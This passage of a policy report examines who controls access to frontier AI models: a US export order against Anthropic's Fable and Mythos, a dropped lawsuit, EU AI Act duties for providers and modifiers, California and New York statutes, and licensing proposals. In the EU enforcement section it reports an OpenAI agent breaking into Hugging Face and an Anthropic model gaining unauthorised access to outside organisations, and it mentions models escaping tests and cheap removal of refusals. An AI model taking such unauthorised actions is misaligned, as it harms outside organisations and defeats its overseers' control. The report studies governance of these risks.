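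The analogy works for foreigners inside the United States but helps less with people abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export but showing it to a foreigner inside the country is not. The advisory opinions are the stronger argument for people abroad. Distillation is also a poor reason to bar every foreigner, since a laboratory needs huge numbers of answers to distill a model and a typical user asks for only a few.

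The essay mentions another possible defence for Anthropic, an exception for widely disseminated software. This is hard to reconcile with the main argument, because if people can use Fable without Anthropic releasing any of it, Anthropic has hardly disseminated the software. The exception seems better suited to open-weight models, which their developers do distribute.

Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible, though he wrote on 15 June, before the letter was public, and had to infer its legal basis. His view holds up for weights and perhaps for some outputs, but the Harvard essay has the better argument about the order Lutnick issued, which barred all use by all foreigners. Other laws would not obviously have served the government better. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them protects "informational materials",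 which may include what a model writes.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act is a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. On 30 July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress. There is no sign that it has become law since.

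Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as evidence that existing law doesn't cover remote use, since otherwise the House wouldn't have needed to pass it. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have.

The bill's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they aren't allowed to buy. Four senators introduced their own version in December 2025. It defines remote access as access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea or China through cloud services such as processors and storage (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). The think tank IAPS says in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the law could also change how BIS sees its power over remote access to AI models. An order against every foreigner would still go well beyond the Senate version.

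In November 2026 BIS addressed rented chips with a new rule. An exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Because the licence covers the shipment of the chips, BIS did not have to declare that remote use is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. BIS's choice of a more conventional basis, when it had time to write a general rule, is modest evidence against the theory behind the Anthropic order.

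### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known court challenge to the order ended before a judge could rule. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable and employed developers in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use the model. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act and other laws, and that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. It asked the court to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it.

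Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The dismissal left the legal question open, and it may stay open for some time. A customer has little reason to keep paying lawyers once its software works again, and the government can lift an order before a court rules. BIS could therefore send a similar letter to another developer before any court has ruled on the question.

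### A rule about nationality

Lutnick barred foreigners from using the models, but American citizens lost access too. Suppose the hospital chatbot described earlier runs on Fable, and 40 of the hospital's 500 nurses are foreign nationals without permanent residence. All the nurses' requests reach Anthropic under the vendor's account, without identifying the sender. Anthropic can block the 40 only by cutting off all 500, along with the vendor's other hospitals. A provider has to treat every user as barred when a rule depends on a fact it doesn't record and one mistake can bring criminal penalties.

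Providers could start recording nationality, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider controls of this kind. But checking passports would not be enough, because a French citizen with permanent residence in the United States doesn't count as foreign under these rules. Before its nurses could use a program that shortens letters, the hospital would have to collect their immigration papers and give them to the vendor. An intelligence service could still get access by using an American's account.

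A rule is more practical if it depends on something the provider already knows. The relaxation of 26 June allowed access for all staff at named organisations, so Anthropic could start restoring access without asking anyone for a passport. BIS's rule on chips similarly depends on where a customer is headquartered, which a data centre can usually find out. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also publish technical criteria for the models that concern it, using a temporary category that already exists in the regulations. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence.

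Companies also need notice before they lose access to a model. Stamos thought it lucky that Fable had been available for only a few days, because few companies depended on it yet. If the government had cut off Claude Opus 4.8 in the same way, he said, systems would have failed around the world, because most companies have never tested switching to another model. He cited Niels Provos, a former Google security engineer, who advises companies to keep an open-weight model as a backup.

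## What EU and US state law requires of those who deploy or modify models

The US government cut off access to Fable and Mythos with an unpublished letter, but the European Union, California and New York regulate powerful models through public statutes. All three put most of the duties on the company that trains a model and require much less of those who later modify or deploy it.

### The hospital chatbot under the AI Act

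The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the products that companies build on them, which it calls AI systems. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model must document how it developed the model, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties apply whether the provider sells access through an API or publishes the weights.

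In the hospital example, these duties belong to the company that trained the model, while the vendor is responsible for the chatbot. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes this division. Since 2 August 2026, for example, the vendor has had to make sure that users know they are dealing with AI. The hospital has few duties for now. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, deployers must disclose deepfakes, some AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and the use of emotion recognition, but a hospital that only shortens letters does none of these things.

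If the system were high-risk, the hospital would also have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights. A deployer can take on the provider's duties for a system by changing its purpose. For example, if the hospital started using the letter chatbot to rank emergency patients, Article 25 would make the hospital the provider of a high-risk system, even if it had not changed the model's weights.

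None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amending law that delayed Article 27 has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the law also delayed the other duties for most high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, the same date as Article 27. For AI built into regulated products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The amendment did not delay the rules on general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

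### The one-third rule

A vendor that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new model only if it changes the original significantly, as the European Commission interprets the law in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The change must be to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission uses computing power as an indicator. It generally presumes a significant change if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

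If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A vendor that used 9 × 10^24 operations to modify the model would normally remain an ordinary customer, while one that used 1.1 × 10^25 would become a provider. The Commission asks a vendor that becomes a provider this way to document only its own changes and the new training data.

Providers often keep secret how much computing power they used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fallback threshold for modifiers that can't know or estimate this figure. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A vendor that knows the model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train may therefore use three times as much computing power to modify it as a vendor that doesn't know.

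Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below both thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. If the model in the example has 200 billion weights, the vendor would have to train it on about 8.3 trillion tokens, or more than 8 billion discharge letters of 1,000 tokens each, to reach 10^25 operations. One pass through the 6,000 examples of insecure code that misaligned GPT-4o would take this model about 3.6 × 10^18 operations, assuming 500 tokens per example, which is nearly three million times less than that threshold.

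According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission set a high threshold so that developers could build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden, and it expected few modifications at the time to reach it. The rule is also practical because a vendor can calculate computing power before training starts but can test behaviour only afterwards. Most fine-tuning is harmless, and treating every small company that does it as a model provider would create a lot of paperwork and do little for safety.

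The rule is a poor guide to danger, though, because it measures the compute used to modify a model, and removing a model's refusals takes little compute. The Commission could still argue that someone who did this to a very capable model had significantly changed its systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, each case needs its own assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission also tells modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold. A vendor that relied on this advice would have a good defence.

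The threshold does not apply to the original provider. A model that its provider later fine-tunes counts as the same model, however much computing power the provider uses, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). An update that makes a chatbot more persuasive therefore doesn't create a new model, but the provider's existing duties continue, including keeping its documentation up to date.

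### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported from an internal note that the Commission had made reviewing the Act's computing threshold one of its priorities for 2026.

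Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on. Publishing the weights does not exempt a provider from any of these duties. For less capable models, open-source developers can skip some of the documentation, but only if the licence allows free use without monetisation. A licence like Kimi K3's would probably not qualify, because it requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot.

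Most large providers follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. A provider that stays outside the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*), so refusing to sign doesn't remove the duties.

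The Code's safety and security chapter lists controlling access as one way to reduce risk. Its examples include limiting API access to vetted users, widening access gradually as evidence comes in, and not publishing the weights at first. OpenAI's and Anthropic's trusted-access schemes fit this description, but the Code does not prescribe tiers or who belongs in them. Signatories also promise to give independent evaluators adequate access to their models.

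Signatories must define which attackers their security measures should stop, including insiders, and protect the weights until they publish or delete them. They must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they release a model, and give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining their reasoning, normally by the time of release. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the companies still decide whether to release the model.

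### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents and information, and it can test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to require access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

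The Commission can require access, whereas AISI depended on OpenAI's cooperation to test Astra. This makes the Commission's tests harder for a provider to obstruct. The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off logs of the testers' activity, which keeps the tests confidential but makes it harder for the provider to notice if someone misuses the access to copy the weights.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under *Article 101*, a provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

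The Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial look at the evidence suggests a breach of the Act. This is the closest the Act comes to a veto over release. A provider might challenge such an order in court, because the emergency power appears in the implementing regulation, and the articles of the Act that regulation is based on concern the arrangements for evaluations and fines.

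The EU's procedure for fines gives companies more protection than the US export order gave Anthropic. The Commission must tell the provider what it thinks the provider did wrong and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel or reduce the fine. If the weights are already public, the Commission could still fine the developer and put pressure on companies that host the model.

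### Enforcement so far

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if those discussions fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their extra duties. The Commission did not name the recipients and left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

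By October, OpenAI and Anthropic were known to have received questions from the EU AI Office about the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

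Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market, and a model still being tested may not be on any market yet. But the Commission's FAQ includes risks that stem from development, and the duty to notify can begin before a model is finished. No court has ruled on the question, but the broader reading seems more sensible because a model can do damage or be stolen before its launch.

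There is no sign that the Commission has fined a provider or had a model withdrawn. Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, but it is reasonable to worry about its resources. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported, before the new powers took effect, that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several campaign groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

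### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. The model in the one-third example, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, would trigger extra duties in Europe but not in California. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not cover the hospital or its vendor unless one of them trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

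California's *SB 53* requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessment. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A California Legislature analysis of the bill lists a developer's failure to follow its own framework as a violation.

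That last provision gives voluntary promises some legal force. If a covered developer's framework rules out releasing a model until its safeguards are good enough, and the developer releases it anyway, California can sue. But the developer writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A $1 million fine is also small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue, so bad publicity and later lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents.

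New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to SB 53. It now covers the same two groups of developers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers must publish and follow a risk framework, file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

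New York differs most in how it will supervise developers. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so the duties could grow without a new statute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, although the governor's December 2025 announcement mentioned $3 million for repeat violations.

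Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model or lets an official block a release. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer, as it would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version relies on disclosure instead. The New York office's power to write rules probably doesn't extend to creating a licensing system, which would need a new law.

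The high threshold is the other main weakness. A developer that builds a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations has no duties under either law, and someone who cheaply removes the safeguards from a larger model will normally have none either. The laws are more useful as a source of information, because regulators could learn from incident reports which safeguards fail. California must publish anonymised summaries of these reports from 2027, according to ZwillGen.

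### Attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. Skadden warned in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the Justice Department might sue over the RAISE Act, but there is no sign that a court has blocked either state's law.

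Congress has considered several proposals. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; wording quoted in Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That would presumably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave states some room to regulate how hospitals or employers use AI. In return, the largest developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

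A later Senate draft would go much further than the House version, which would replace state disclosure rules with federal disclosure and audits. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power that neither state has.

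Neither draft appears to have become law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. A federal override of state law is still possible, but its supporters will need Democratic votes and will probably have to offer stronger federal rules in exchange. Developers will therefore probably have to comply with the RAISE Act when it takes effect in January.

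The table compares the laws as they stood in early December 2026. None of them requires a developer to wait for official approval before each release, unlike China's filing system for new public chatbots.

| Law | Who is covered | Review before deployment | Can anyone refuse permission? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Providers, usually of models trained with more than 10^23 operations | Documentation only | No permission needed, but the Commission can block a model in an emergency or seek its withdrawal | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
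| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Provider tests the model and assesses its risks | As above | As above |
| EU AI Act: modifiers | Those who use more than a third of the original computing power, as a rule | Documentation of the change | As above, once the modifier counts as a provider | As above |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Deployers | Some must assess the effect on fundamental rights | No approval of the assessment needed | For most duties, 3% of turnover or €15 million |
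| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Large developers assess catastrophic risk and publish a summary | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two groups as in California | Large developers follow a published risk framework | No | $1 million per violation, possibly more for repeat violations |

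## Who should decide, and by what procedure

None of these European or state laws creates a licensing system, so providers still make most decisions about access. The US government sometimes intervenes, but without a clear procedure. Several proposals from 2026 would give more of these decisions to a government department or to an independent body that licenses models, much as regulators certify aircraft.

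### The provider

The best argument for letting the provider decide is that it knows the model and can act precisely. It has unpublished test results, sees users' requests, and can send a suspicious one to a weaker model instead of shutting down the whole product. No official could do this for millions of users. But a provider sees only its own traffic, and it knows less than an intelligence agency about who is planning an attack.

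A provider also earns money from releasing its model. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Providers do sometimes slow down despite this incentive. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

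A provider could abuse its position by shutting out competitors. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, which makes programming software, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Refusing to supply a competitor is normal for a business, but it would be hard to accept from a company with the only model that could find the flaws in everyone's software.

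### A government department

Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. A government department can also apply one rule to every provider, including careless ones, and has classified information about attackers. Lifland expects officials to make contested judgements when they block models, but still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

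Officials know less about the models than AI companies do. Amodei acknowledges in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information they need to make complicated tradeoffs. A department that cannot match AI companies' salaries will depend on those companies for much of what it knows.

Governments also use the models they would judge. The NSA decides which models the June executive order covers, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it may benefit from having a strong hacking model before the people who repair software do. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer before it tried to exclude the company. A president could similarly use power over releases to punish a critic or reward a donor.

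### An independent licensing body

An independent body would neither sell products nor face elections. It could hire specialists, publish its reasons and treat similar cases alike. At first it would know less than the providers or the intelligence agencies, and it would have to rely on the companies it regulates for staff and access to their systems.

The US Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei recommends as a model for AI, works as a specialist licensing agency, although it is part of a government department. It depends on the companies it regulates, letting aircraft makers' own employees do much of the certification work because they know the designs best. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX under this system. In 2018 and 2019, two of the aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings led their software to push the nose down, and 346 people died.

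A licensing body can also be too cautious, because the public would blame it for an attack carried out with a model it had approved, but probably not for an attack on a hospital that a model it had refused could have helped protect. It may not stay independent. In 2025 the US Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of several agencies that Congress had designed to be independent, while lawsuits over the dismissals continued.

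### Amodei's proposals of June and November

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June 2026, two days before the export order on Fable and Mythos. He argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also asked for protection against political favouritism.

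Anthropic (2026) published a framework with the essay. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to hire an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report, use the most capable models and publish a review.

A government agency could act in any of these cases:

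- The developer has not published the required documents or completed the evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found that the model, even with its safeguards, poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests several ways to restrain the agency. For example, the agency might have to ask a court for each measure, and an emergency measure might lapse if no court upheld it.

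Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model would help beginners make a dangerous virus despite its filters. The agency could ask a court to keep the model off the market. But if only the agency's own scientists believed this, one of the suggested restraints would prevent the agency from acting, as long as a qualified evaluator had been given enough time and access. This restraint protects a developer from a hostile minister by giving the evaluator great influence. However, the developer may be able to choose the evaluator, and the scheme would then depend on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic recognises the danger of such "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

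The framework is also weaker than the comparison with the FAA suggests. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before an airline can carry passengers in a new design. Under the framework, a developer could release a model without a licence, and the agency would have to find a violation before it could act.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the passages Lifland quotes, the government should be able to block a company's training and internal use of a model as well as its release, using a well-defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as a company's employees. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls part of the plan close to a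 licence to train. OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day calling for shared limits on superintelligence, but Parekh notes that it gives the government no role in enforcing them.

The November plan would also limit developers' access to their own models. A company that developed a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer. He would also rather cap the computing power used for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. A cap would require fewer judgements about each model, which would make it harder for officials to show favouritism.

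### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks used the term for Amodei's November plan. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its dominance. It is unclear how widely the industry shares Sacks's view. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) says that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, while Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay.

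The June framework would place no duties on a start-up below both its revenue and spending limits, so the simplest version of the charge, that the rules would crush small competitors, does not apply to it. If anything, the exemption is too generous, since a small company could still build a dangerous model.

The charge is stronger for open weights. The framework would judge a model together with its safeguards, which anyone who downloads the weights can remove. A closed model could therefore pass when an equally capable open one failed, which would help companies like Anthropic. The open model would be riskier, so Anthropic's interest in the rule does not make the rule wrong, but that interest is a good reason for someone else to write the final version and set the thresholds.

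Critics also disagree about state laws. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law should replace state rules because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. Amodei wants federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both points, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Keeping liability seems right under any of these schemes, because a licence might otherwise protect a company that knew about a danger the licensing body had missed.

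### The Senate bill

Congress has not adopted any of these ideas. In late September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill to make safety reviews mandatory. A Republican objection blocked it, and Warner promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). A single senator can block a bill that the Senate is trying to pass without a vote, so the objection does not show what a majority wanted.

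Senate talks between the two parties were also going badly. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. The same day, AI executives met Trump at the White House, where House Speaker Mike Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

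### Three tiers run by a regulator

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators sort AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone could use its deliberately limited systems anonymously or download their weights. Tier 2 is for research and business, and its users would face registration and identity checks that become stricter as the systems become more capable. Tier 3 contains the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations could use them, and nobody could publish their weights.

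The regulator would give each system four ratings from 1 to 3, for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the possible consequences in its field (D), and its purpose and safety record (S). The highest rating determines the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

If the hospital chatbot gets a 2 for capability and no more than 2 for anything else, it belongs in Tier 2. If the vendor then lets it work unsupervised for hours on the hospital's network, its autonomy rating and its tier both rise to 3, even though nobody has changed the model. Changing the tier when the deployment changes addresses a weakness of reviews that test a model once with one set of tools.

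Taking the maximum also produces odd results. Aviation counts as a high-consequence field, so a small model that only summarises weather reports for pilots could end up in Tier 3. The paper gives no numerical boundaries between the tiers and does not explain how a hospital would prove it deserves Tier 3 access. It favours having an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, make the decisions, with an international organisation publishing common criteria. The paper acknowledges that restricting the best systems concentrates power, and that some developers will publish their weights anyway.

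### Six tests for a fair decision

Whoever decides, the procedure should pass six tests. Each would help prevent a failure that has already happened or could easily happen.

| Test | What the decision-maker must do | Failure it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Say in advance what a model or applicant has to show | A provider favours well-known companies by asking vaguely how much an applicant could "strengthen" cybersecurity |
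| Stated evidence | Tell the affected party what the problem is, in secret if necessary | The Commerce Department cut off Fable without giving Anthropic details of its concern |
| Deadline | Decide by a fixed date | OpenAI had to restrict GPT-5.6 without being able to tell customers when the restriction would end |
| Equal treatment | Apply the same test to competitors with similar abilities | The government restricts one company's model and leaves a rival's equally capable model on sale |
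| Right of appeal | Let someone new examine the case | A researcher passes an identity check, is refused anyway, and learns from support staff that they cannot find out why |
| End date | Let the restriction lapse unless new evidence justifies renewing it | A limit continues after attackers can download an equally capable model |

A deadline needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval will let dangerous models through if the agency is understaffed, while automatic refusal lets the agency block a model by doing nothing. For most models, approval is the better default. For a model that its developer rates at the highest risk level, the agency should be able to ask a court for a short extension.

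Six months seems a sensible limit for restrictions based on cyber abilities, because open models take roughly that long to catch up. Restrictions on help with biological weapons could last longer, since defenders need more time. In an emergency, the decision-maker could impose a restriction first, then provide the evidence and a hearing within days.

The June framework does fairly well on these tests. It lists the grounds for action, requires equal standards for equally capable models and offers fast court review. But it sets no deadline for the agency's ordinary review and no maximum length for a ban, which would last until the developer corrected the violation. Rozenshtein likewise concluded from the Fable order that Congress needs to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the federal government is to switch models on and off.

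A provider can give a specific reason each time it refuses an application for a higher tier, and have a person review any new evidence, even though it cannot hold a court hearing for every applicant.

### What pathogen licensing offers

The United States already licenses access to dangerous pathogens and toxins that researchers need. A laboratory that wants to keep any of the several dozen on the government's list, including the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. It must also name a responsible official, secure the material and admit inspectors. The FBI checks each person who will have access. Registration lasts at most three years, and a laboratory can appeal a refusal within 30 days.

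| Rule for pathogens | Equivalent for models | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| The government publishes a list of organisms and reviews it every two years | A published list of dangerous abilities | Genes identify a bacterium, but a model's abilities change with its tools, and two years is too long |
| The FBI checks everyone with access | Checks on employees who can copy the weights, and on a small tier of testers | Nobody could do this for the millions who use a public chatbot |
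| Laboratories need approval for certain experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug | Approval before fine-tuning that removes refusals | Someone with downloaded weights can do this unseen |
| Weakened strains can be exempt until someone restores their virulence | Lighter rules for models that never learned dangerous material | Trained refusals should not earn an exemption, because they are too easy to remove |
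| Laboratories record what they hold and need approval to transfer it | A register of every copy of a closed model's weights | Nobody can trace copies of published weights |

Pathogens can multiply too, but a thief still needs a laboratory and practical skill to use them. A copied model works as well for a thief with suitable computers as it does for its developer. The pathogen system is therefore a good guide to licensing the few organisations that hold the weights of the most capable closed models, but a poor one for licensing those models' users.

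Licensing has not eliminated accidents or misuse. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, sent before Congress tightened the rules, came from a scientist with authorised access at an army laboratory. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that another army laboratory had been shipping live anthrax to dozens of laboratories, because its staff believed they had killed it. Inspectors can check a laboratory's procedures without noticing that one doesn't work, just as an auditor could approve a classifier that misses an important kind of attack.

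The rules also made research more expensive. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) studied papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the stricter laws of 2001 and 2002, and found that the funding spent per paper rose by a factor of roughly two to five. Research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, although many had feared it would. Funding rose sharply after the 2001 attacks, which may explain part of both results. If model licensing had similar costs, large companies could bear them more easily than university groups, so public funding for applicants would matter.

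### Independent researchers

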